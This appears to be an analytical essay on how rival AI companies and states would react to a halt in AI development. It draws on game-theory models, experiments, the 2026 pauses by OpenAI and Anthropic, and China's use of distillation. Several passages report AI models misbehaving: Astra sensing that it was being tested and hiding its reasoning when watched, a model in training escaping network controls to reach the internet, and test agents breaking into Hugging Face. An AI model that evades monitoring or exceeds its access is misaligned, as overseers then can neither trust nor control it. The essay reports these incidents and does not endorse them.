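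If the rival keeps racing, the leader starts racing again and loses very little: its payoff is 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. If the rival also slows down, the paper's formulas give the leader about 0.370. With these numbers, slowing down is better for the leader if it thinks the rival has at least a 17% chance of joining. The parameters are illustrative, and a leader with more to lose from giving up first place would need a higher chance. Still, the example shows that a selfish developer can rationally try restraint even when it thinks the rival will probably keep racing.

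Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Developers often have internal models that outsiders haven't seen, which Fudenberg and Koh represent as a delay between building a model and deploying it. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a developer can build in secret before its rival notices and responds. In the middle range, provided the hazard never rises too high, pacing by both developers holds only if the delay is below some limit. A leader that wants others to slow down too therefore needs a way to prove that it has slowed and to check that they have. Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, so publishing safety work might help if it speeds up safety for both developers.

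The developers in Gan's model can't trust or retaliate in this way, because each chooses one research share for the whole takeoff. An analyst might use Gan's approach for a rival committed to a fixed plan, and Fudenberg and Koh's for one that watches the leader closely and can change course.

### People playing the race

These models all assume that developers work out what is best for them. To find out what people do in such a race, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and included 338 of them in the main analysis (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026). They paired the participants, told each to play a company in a technology race, and had them choose between Safe and Unsafe development every round.

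A Safe choice moved the player forward one step and an Unsafe choice one and a half. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and the players split the prize if they tied. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

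The researchers registered their main predictions in advance. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected each player's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players in both the 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. Players in a 10% group, added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

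The prize may explain why such high risks deterred so few people. Against an opponent who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win a nine-round game. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their predictions, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. For a player who had just chosen Safe in a roughly level race, an Unsafe choice by the opponent multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.9, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%. The effect was weaker in the type of statistical model they had registered in advance. There, it would raise a 50% chance to 57%, and it just missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057).

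The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, by the paper's estimates, slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead.

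These patterns suggest that a leader's restraint encourages restraint in its rivals, as some of the economists' models predict. They also suggest that the leader may be the one to abandon restraint once a rival overtakes it, because players who fell behind after a period of mutual safety were more tempted to take risks.

The experiment is still weak evidence about a real halt. The researchers didn't assign anyone to hold back, so they can't tell whether one player's Safe choice caused the other's or whether both were responding to earlier play. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a catastrophe in Gan's model ruins everyone. Players also couldn't make public commitments. Every player had a rival and the same prize to win, so the experiment can't show how much less risk people would take without competition. A more direct test would have one player in each pair commit to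 Safe in front of the other, and compare these pairs with pairs in which neither could commit.

### Language models playing the same race

An analyst might use language models to stand in for a rival, since they can play out a race many times at little cost. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) had seven models play the two-player game and compared them with the human participants. Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote the paper.

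The models differed enormously. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ran from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Models with a similar average could also react to their opponents quite differently. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next choice from the state of the game, and measured how much of its predictions rested on the opponent's last move:

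| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Weight of the opponent's last move in the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |

GPT-5.4-nano took risks about as often as people did but responded little to its opponent's last move. Claude Sonnet 5 was far more cautious than people but about as responsive to its opponent. A leader that slowed down could expect a rival like Claude Sonnet 5 to change its behaviour, while a rival like GPT-5-nano would hardly react. The weight on each factor shows how much it helps predict a choice, not whether it caused the choice. For Claude Opus 5, the opponent's last move had a weight of 43%, but only because both players chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and Safe when it was high, so their moves matched.

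Falling behind had no consistent effect on how often the models chose Unsafe. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the researchers told it to act as a risk-seeking executive, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time whatever its position. Changing the instruction from the most cautious executive to the most risk-seeking one raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points across the models tested. By contrast, people's appetite for risk, measured before the game, was almost unrelated to how they played.

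Pham and colleagues also checked whether a model could follow the game. They gave a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 685 test questions. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly updated the state of the race after a round only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Its play also changed when the researchers replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q, and the change depended on which letter stood for which word.

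The results, which the paper describes as exploratory, show how the tested models behaved under particular prompts. They give no reason to think a simulated rival would respond to a halt as a real company would, because the simulated response depends largely on the choice of model and the wording of the instructions. An analyst could still use such runs, as she would red teaming, to find reactions she hadn't thought of, and then judge how likely they are from evidence about the actual rival.

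## Checking the prediction against what developers have done

Developers have given the public some idea of how they would treat a careless or cautious competitor, and in the second half of 2026 two of them each held something back while the other watched. Both the statements and the actions are evidence of how a rival would respond to a halt. A published safety policy is a stated response function wherever it says what the company will do if a competitor acts in a certain way, though the company may act differently when the time comes.

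### What developers say they will do

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs before the company releases it or develops it further. OpenAI rewrote it in April 2025 and added a clause about competitors. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective". It didn't specify more protective than what, but presumably it meant the rival's.

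Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. In an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez (2026) paraphrases it as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." The paraphrase leaves out all four of OpenAI's conditions, but Rodriguez is right that the clause makes one company's safety requirements depend on another's conduct.

OpenAI's reasoning works better for misuse than for accidents. Once a rival's unguarded model is available, a criminal can use that one, so a second model with weaker safeguards may add little danger. But the risk of an accident during a company's own training adds to whatever risk the rival has already created. Also, if every developer adopted such a clause, each would keep its safeguards a little above those of the least careful company, and one careless release could lower the standard for all of them.

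OpenAI didn't commit itself to any response if a rival slows down, so the clause doesn't directly show how a developer would respond to a halt. It matters indirectly because one developer's reaction can trigger another's. Suppose a third developer, which the halt doesn't cover, contributes 2 points of risk with its normal safeguards and 4 if it relaxes them. It relaxes them only if the rival speeds up, which on the experts' figures happens 25% of the time without the halt and 50% with it. The third developer then contributes an average of 2.5 points without the halt and 3 with it, which reduces the halt's benefit from 2 points to 1.5. If OpenAI's third condition works as intended, the third developer's risk would stay close to 2 points, and most of that half-point reduction would disappear.

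Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later took a firmer position. In a post reported by Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* in September 2026, he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". But a social media post is weaker evidence than a policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published for regulators in May 2026, described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of the company's approach.

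Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made its promise to stop depend on its own judgement of the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that he believed AI could be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Competitors can tell from this that Anthropic expects to continue, but not what evidence would change its mind.

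RogerDearnaley offers one defence of that position in a comment on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose Anthropic thinks there is about an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI quickly, and only 60% if someone else does. Stopping alone is then the worse choice. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that stopping doesn't slow anyone else. Suppose a slower race would go well 95% of the time. Stopping would then be better if it had more than a 57% chance of slowing the others. The comparison also assumes that the outcome depends on a single builder. If several companies carry on in parallel, as in Gan's model, the others pose a danger whether or not Anthropic stops.

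Amodei expects rivals to respond to Anthropic by copying its safety practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and describes how it works in hiring. When a recruit joins because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi likes this mechanism but points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to name a practice they think it values, so competitors may get a false impression of how much the practice matters. He also objects that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race faster as well as to adopt better practices. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that being ahead makes the example more powerful but also accelerates the field.

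### The record from August to November 2026

The table lists what OpenAI and Anthropic held back or released in those months. The dates of Anthropic's releases and of its disclosure to investors come from Tech Trenches, a technology blog that is highly critical of the company.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Describes a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
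| 1 September | OpenAI | Gives its Astra model the highest danger rating for cyberattacks |
| 12 September | Anthropic | Amodei calls for slower development, and rivals agree within a day |
| 20 September | OpenAI | A model in training gets past network controls; an 11-day stop follows |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra |
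| 26 October | Anthropic | Tells investors it has delayed training a new model by more than a month |
| 5 November | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 30 November | Both | Amodei gives dates for the delay; OpenAI calls for shared limits |

Each company kept releasing models while the other held something back. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* mentions a Washington Post report that the leading companies in general have done the same.

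### OpenAI's pauses

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, its next model, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both as reasons for slowing down. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models meant for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

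OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and said that securing its research systems had caused great cost and delays. But the restraint was partial, as OpenAI made clear that it hadn't paused all research or all training, and hadn't paused any customer products.

OpenAI's handling of Astra offers a rare chance to compare a company's stated policy with what it did. When a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be at that level. By 18 August it had paused many Astra workloads, but it allowed training and evaluation that met its new security requirements to continue. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. OpenAI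 may well have followed its rule, since the rule allows work to resume once the safeguards have been specified, and OpenAI specifies them. Someone who had read only "halt further development" would have predicted a longer and more complete stop.

OpenAI then released Astra. Rodriguez calls the pause admirable and expensive but criticises the release. The outside testers had found that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. Others thought the pause was too small to matter much. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, as saying that keeping humans in charge "will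 take more than a unilateral temporary pause".

The September pause was shorter but broader. A model in training exploited a fault in the network settings and gained limited access to the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on a safety paper that OpenAI published in November. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, KTVU reported in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of each such training run before continuing it.

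Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into this episode. Nobody prepares a model for release in two days, so the release was not a race response. It also doesn't show that Anthropic ignored the pause, since any response might have taken months to appear.

### Agreement on pacing

Researchers inside the companies were already complaining about the race. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported on 9 September that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called the idea of racing forward at all costs absurd. Three days later, Amodei's first essay proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first of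 these without waiting for anyone else.

Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours. Altman said that "pacing" didn't mean stopping, and that companies shouldn't wait for a law before acting. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying the United States had to keep its lead over China, according to Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness*.

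Martin, of the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. In a true prisoner's dilemma, though, an assurance wouldn't help. It would help in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the problem is trust. The executives' statements fit that description, but a company that meant to race regardless could say the same things, so an analyst shouldn't give the statements much weight until the companies give something up to back them.

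OpenAI's use of outside evaluators is the best example of a rival copying Anthropic. OpenAI endorsed the idea and later signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators will get access to some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, including unreleased models, source code and training data. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

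This is what Amodei's Race to the Top would predict, but he was not the only influence on OpenAI. The company linked the agreements to the White House accord, in which it had promised independent assessments. California had also sued it the same week over what the state called a loss of control of its models. OpenAI might have signed even if Anthropic had done nothing. Letting evaluators in is also easier to copy than a slowdown, since a company can do it and keep developing at full speed. Thezvi adds that neither company's evaluators have had quite the access they were promised, because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

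### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's statement

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy) and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what people intend). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January.

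Anthropic also adopted a trial rule for models that advance the frontier. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company will wait 14 days after training such a model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Tech Trenches points out that safety work is exempt and that Anthropic decides what qualifies.

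The same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The statement proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, without giving figures, and calls on developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before going past successive capability thresholds. OpenAI also gave information relevant to estimating reactions, saying that it was making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards" and that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

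If that is accurate, OpenAI doesn't know enough about what its rivals are doing to match their restraint. OpenAI has tried to help by publishing its progress on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If other developers did the same, each could see roughly how fast the others were advancing. But a developer that learned it was behind might speed up.

The two statements can't be a reaction and a counter-reaction, because they came out within hours of each other. Competitors could also have learned of the delay before 30 November. Tech Trenches found it in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, listed among the risks that might slow the company relative to its competitors. Any measurement of OpenAI's response should therefore begin in October. Ten days after the filing, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting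 security flaws. Only vetted customers received it, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Ten days is much too short for Anthropic's delay to have caused the release, though the delay could have affected the timing by a few days.

### Why the record can't settle the question

To learn how rivals react to restraint, an analyst would want to know what they would have done without it. The study of Italy's ChatGPT ban could compare Italian programmers with those in other European countries, but there is no comparison group to show how rivals would have acted if OpenAI had kept training through September. KTVU's list of incidents also includes break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google as well as OpenAI, so a rival that became more careful in the autumn may have been reacting to its own model's behavior rather than to OpenAI's pause.

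Release dates are especially poor evidence, since developers plan releases months in advance. Suppose an analyst starts with the experts' estimate of a 50% chance that a rival speeds up when the leader stops. She thinks a rival that was speeding up would have a 95% chance of releasing a new model within two months, and one that wasn't would have a 90% chance, because it had a release planned anyway. If she sees a release, she should raise her estimate only to about 51%. She would learn much more from the share of computing power the rival devotes to capability research, or from whether it cut its safety tests short, but companies seldom publish either.

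The pauses were also short compared with the year-long halt in the running example. A rival can't hire a research team or build a data centre in 11 days, and it would have little reason to, since OpenAI could resume at any time. When OpenAI described its two-week pause in August, the pause had already ended. A government order lasting a year would give the rival time to respond and reason to believe that the leader would stay stopped. So even if nobody reacted to the pauses of 2026, that would not be strong evidence that nobody would react to a year-long halt.

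Outsiders also have to take the companies' word for much of the record. Tech Trenches makes this criticism most forcefully about Anthropic's delay, arguing that nobody outside the company saw the original date in November or will see training start, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is finished. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggests that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining other models and been due to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. In that case, there would be little restraint for a rival to react to.

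There are some reasons to believe Anthropic's claim of a delay. Jacob Young, replying to Archimedes, thinks an employee would probably blow the whistle if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. Even Tech Trenches believes something changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. RogerDearnaley adds that Anthropic has made other sacrifices, such as moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. These arguments make it likely that Anthropic delayed something, but they don't show how much the delay will slow its next model.

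Critics also suspect commercial motives. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's warnings this year have tended to coincide with a product launch or a fundraising event, though it concedes it can't prove the timing was deliberate. Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares eleven days before the second essay. Amodei's proposed law would require testing, evaluators inside companies and a wait of 60 to 90 days, and a company that rich can afford these more easily than a newcomer trying to catch up. Martin expects the stock market to create the opposite incentive, since investors may punish companies that slow down. AI stocks did fall after the September essay.

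The evidence from share prices is ambiguous. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei described the delay, so investors don't seem to have considered it a serious loss. But an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay.

Restraint with a commercial motive would still be real, and a delay reduces danger by the same amount whatever the reason for it. But the motive helps predict how long the restraint will last. If Anthropic slows down partly because customers, recruits and investors reward it for doing so, it will probably speed up again when they stop, and competitors who suspect this have less reason to slow down too. January will provide a small test. If a rival has released a clearly better model by then and Anthropic still extends the delay because its safety work isn't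 finished, outsiders will be able to see that it gave something up.

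## Estimating how a rival state responds

A government's laws can bind every developer in its own country but not another state. A rival state also cares about its security and has more ways to react than a company does. It can order its developers to speed up or slow down, pay for their chips, steal a competitor's work or cut off exports in return.

Theorists have built several models of two states racing to use a dangerous technology first. Three of them differ on how a rival responds when the other side holds back, because they rest on different assumptions about what restraint changes.

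### When a lagging state cuts corners

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe examine when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to limit its risks. If hostility between two rivals is moderate, or the lagging state isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't deploy the risky technology unless it catches up. If hostility is high and the laggard is close behind, it deploys the technology before making it safe.

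A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a shared disaster costs each state 1, and losing the race costs *e*, a number between 0 and 1 that rises with hostility. A laggard that waits expects to lose. If it deploys now, it wins with probability *w*, causes a disaster with probability *d* and otherwise loses. Gambling is the better choice when

e(w + d) > d.

If the laggard has a 30% chance of winning and a 10% chance of disaster, it gambles when *e* is above 0.25, meaning that losing would be more than a quarter as bad as disaster. If its chance of winning is only 5% and the chance of disaster is the same, it gambles only when *e* is above 0.67, or about two thirds as bad.

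A laggard that catches up can get the same performance at less risk, from a system it understands better. This lowers the shared risk if the laggard was already deploying riskier systems, but raises it if the laggard was waiting, because it now has a reason to deploy. A halt gives a rival time to catch up, so on this model it could make a very hostile rival more careful and a moderately hostile one less careful.

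The model covers how careful a rival is but not how fast it works, because each state's knowledge in the model grows by chance at a fixed rate. Stafford and his co-authors also find that safety improvements can increase risk, because a state may then deploy a technology it would otherwise have left alone. A leader that shared safety research during a halt could increase risk in this way if the research made a dangerous system only slightly safer.

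### When a bigger disaster deters nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. Two states can each deploy AGI, which is worth V to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deploying costs I. The system is safe with probability π, and if it isn't, a catastrophe costs each state D. The expected payoffs are

deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

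letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Suppose V is 40, I is 10, π is 80% and D is 200. The expected payoff is −18 from deploying first and −40 from letting the rival deploy, so a rational state deploys even though it expects a loss. If D doubles to 400, the payoffs are −58 and −80, and deploying is still better by 22.

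Tan calls the range of V in which this happens the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe makes the region wider. In the example, it runs from 12.5 to 62.5 when D is 200, and up to 112.5 when D is 400.

The result depends on assuming that if one state waits, the other deploys at once and just as dangerously. Tan defends this by arguing that the race is already under way, so a state should treat its opponent's acceleration as given. But an analyst of a halt wants to find out how the opponent would react, and Tan assumes the answer. If both states wait, each gets 0, which is better than −18. So under Tan's payoffs, a rival that believed the leader had stopped would have no reason to deploy at a loss and would wait until the technology was worth at least 62.5.

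The cancellation also fails if the states differ in how safe they think each other's systems are. Tan shows that a state which believes its own system is safer has an extra reason to go first, and that this reason grows with D. By the same formula, a state which believes the leader's system is safer has less reason to go first. If a rival puts the chance that its own system is safe at 80% and the leader's at 90%, it gains only 2 by deploying first when D is 200, and does better by letting the leader deploy when D is 400. A leader's visible safety record could therefore restrain a rival, at least if the rival fears catastrophe more than coming second.

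### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that two states can each find it in their own interest to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant field. In the paper's model, each state chooses to race or pause. A state that wins while racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and a state that wins while pausing has none. In a catastrophe, both states lose C, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

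Pausing alone reduces a state's chance of winning. In one of the paper's settings, where the winner takes everything and the outcome depends heavily on capability, racing against a paused opponent multiplies a state's odds by about 4.5. A laggard with a 20% chance would have a 53% chance if it raced while the leader paused. The paper's formulas for that setting give these equilibria:

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | States are level | Leader has an 80% chance of winning |
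|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Both race, or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both race, or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

When C is 5, evenly matched states have a trust problem, like the developers in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. But a clear leader does better by pausing no matter what the laggard does, and once it has paused, the laggard does better by pausing too, so the leader can go first without an agreement. When C is 3, the leader still pauses, but the laggard keeps going to try to overtake it.

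In Roussel and colleagues' model, unlike Tan's, one state's restraint changes the danger for both, because the chance of catastrophe depends on how careful the winner is. Roussel and colleagues also assume that a state can pause and still win. If both pause, each is as likely to win as if both had raced, and one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely. This assumption fits a temporary halt for safety work better than a lasting ban, under which neither state would win.

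Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more likely, citing open letters by researchers, polls of Americans, the 2023 executive order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit that year. This is weak evidence about C, because C should reflect how leaders in Beijing and Washington see the danger, and their concern can fall as well as rise. President Trump, for example, revoked the executive order in January 2025. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

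| Model | Assumption that drives the result | How the rival responds to a halt |
|---|---|---|
| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | Hostility decides how much worse a disaster is than losing | As it catches up, takes more care if it is very hostile and was already close behind, but less care if it is only moderately hostile |
| Tan | If one state waits, the other deploys at once | Deploys, unless it believes the leader has really stopped |
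| Roussel and colleagues | The winner's care decides the danger, and a paused state can still win | Pauses if it thinks a catastrophe would be costly enough |

To choose between these models, an analyst has to ask what the rival's leaders believe about the leading state's intentions, the size of a catastrophe and who would win the race, because the choice can't be made from the models' mathematics.

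### What China gains by following

A rival might also slow down because it has been using the leader's work, a simpler reason that the models leave out. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, argued that China has been using American AI work in this way and that the United States could therefore slow down without losing its lead.

The argument starts with how far China trails the United States in AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch dates models by public release, but American developers often keep their best models to themselves for months, so a ChinaTalk writer adds about two months to the lead as a personal estimate.

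According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, the leading American developers have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power, the institute estimates that this gap alone should put China about 13 months behind.

China may be only about seven months behind, and the institute estimates that the gap would be about 6.5 months longer without *distillation*, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Companies often distil their own models to make smaller ones, but Chinese developers send millions of questions to American models and train on the answers. ChinaTalk prefers the wider term *drafting*, because Chinese developers also save money by copying methods that others have proven, buying training data months later at a lower price,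 and reading published research.

The institute's figures imply that sixteen times the computing power, or four doublings, is worth about 13 months, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. At that rate, 6.5 months corresponds to two doublings, or four times the computing power. This matches 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026), which likens distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. By the same calculation, American developers that gave up half their computing power would lose only about three months of their lead.

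If the United States stops completely, China can still learn from existing American models, so at first nothing changes. Once it has caught up with them, it has no better models to learn from. If it would be 13.5 months behind without any help (the seven-month lag plus 6.5), it won't pass the last American model on its own until 13.5 months after the halt begins.

| Months since the United States stopped | If China keeps its present pace | If China can't draft past the last American model |
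|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 months behind | 7 months behind |
| 7 | Level | Level |
| 12 | 5 months ahead | Level |
| 18 | 11 months ahead | 4.5 months ahead |

ChinaTalk mostly considers milder policies than a complete stop, but this rough calculation gives a break-even point for a year-long halt. China would overtake the Americans within the year only if drafting is worth less than five months to it, or less than three if the Americans also have two months of unreleased progress. The Americans would lose their lead during a two-year halt on any of these figures.

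In the halt example, suppose the rival's danger grows in proportion to its progress. If its year of progress shrinks to seven months, the rival contributes about 2.9 points of risk instead of 5, and the halt lowers total risk by about 7.1 points instead of 5. An analyst would still have to add the risk from any extra effort or carelessness that the halt provokes, which is why the experts raised the rival's figure to 8.

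ChinaTalk also considers a rule that makes American companies hold finished models back for an extra six months of testing. Chinese developers would then wait about six months longer to learn from each new model, so the real gap might stay the same or widen. The gap would look smaller to the public because the best American models would be unreleased.

### Objections to the drafting estimate

The 6.5-month figure is the weakest number in the argument. ChinaTalk acknowledges that the evidence behind it is scarce and consists largely of experiments by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* (2026) describes one experiment in which training a small DeepSeek model on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. This shows that a small model can learn quickly from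 a large one, but it is little evidence of how many months a large Chinese model gains from an American one. The same article reports an estimate by Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, that the gap could almost double without distillation. That agrees with the institute's figure, but experts who follow the same debate and read the same few studies don't give fully independent estimates.

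Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks people have oversold distillation. He accepts that it gives a new model a good start in learning to reason, but denies that it is the main driver of Chinese progress or that cutting off access would slow that progress substantially. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examined Anthropic's disclosures about three Chinese companies' use of its Claude models and judged the impact "very mixed". Much distillation just cleans and refines existing data, which many models can do.

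Chinese developers also devise their own methods. Chan, in written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, described a DeepSeek design that cuts the computing and memory a model needs, and a Moonshot AI design that handles very long texts efficiently. ChinaTalk replies that American developers can copy these methods too, and that companies with more chips can run more experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that if both sides gain equally from a method, a tenfold gap in computing power remains tenfold. Copying mainly helps a follower catch up, and it can get ahead only by out-innovating the leader.

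These claims got a rough test in late 2026, when American developers began blocking distillation. Anthropic reported early evidence that its measures had cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model in November but didn't, partly because of these safeguards. If Beren were entirely right, the safeguards should hardly have mattered. But the article relies on anonymous sources, and a US rule on computing power came into force the same month. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model.

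Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (2026) suggests that the gap, recently three to six months, could grow to nine. If it kept widening towards 13 months while Chinese computing power held up, that would be good evidence for the institute's estimate. But the blocks may not last. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in China that resells access to Claude, where some sellers also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning still leaves its code and actions visible, and Chinese developers seem to have gained most from leading models in coding.

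Companies also differ in ways that the average gap doesn't show. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. One explanation in the Chinese press is that he thought a company could catch up by imitating but not take the lead. If the leader halted, an imitator would struggle more than a company that had already learned to develop models without copying. An analyst estimating when China would overtake a halted United States should therefore study China's most independent developer.

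"Seven months behind" can also mean two things, which scaling01 distinguishes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* A backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the laggard's present ability. A forward-looking gap is how long the laggard will need to reach the leader's present ability. Epoch measures the backward-looking gap, but a government considering a halt needs the forward-looking one. The two are equal only if the laggard improves as fast as the leader did.

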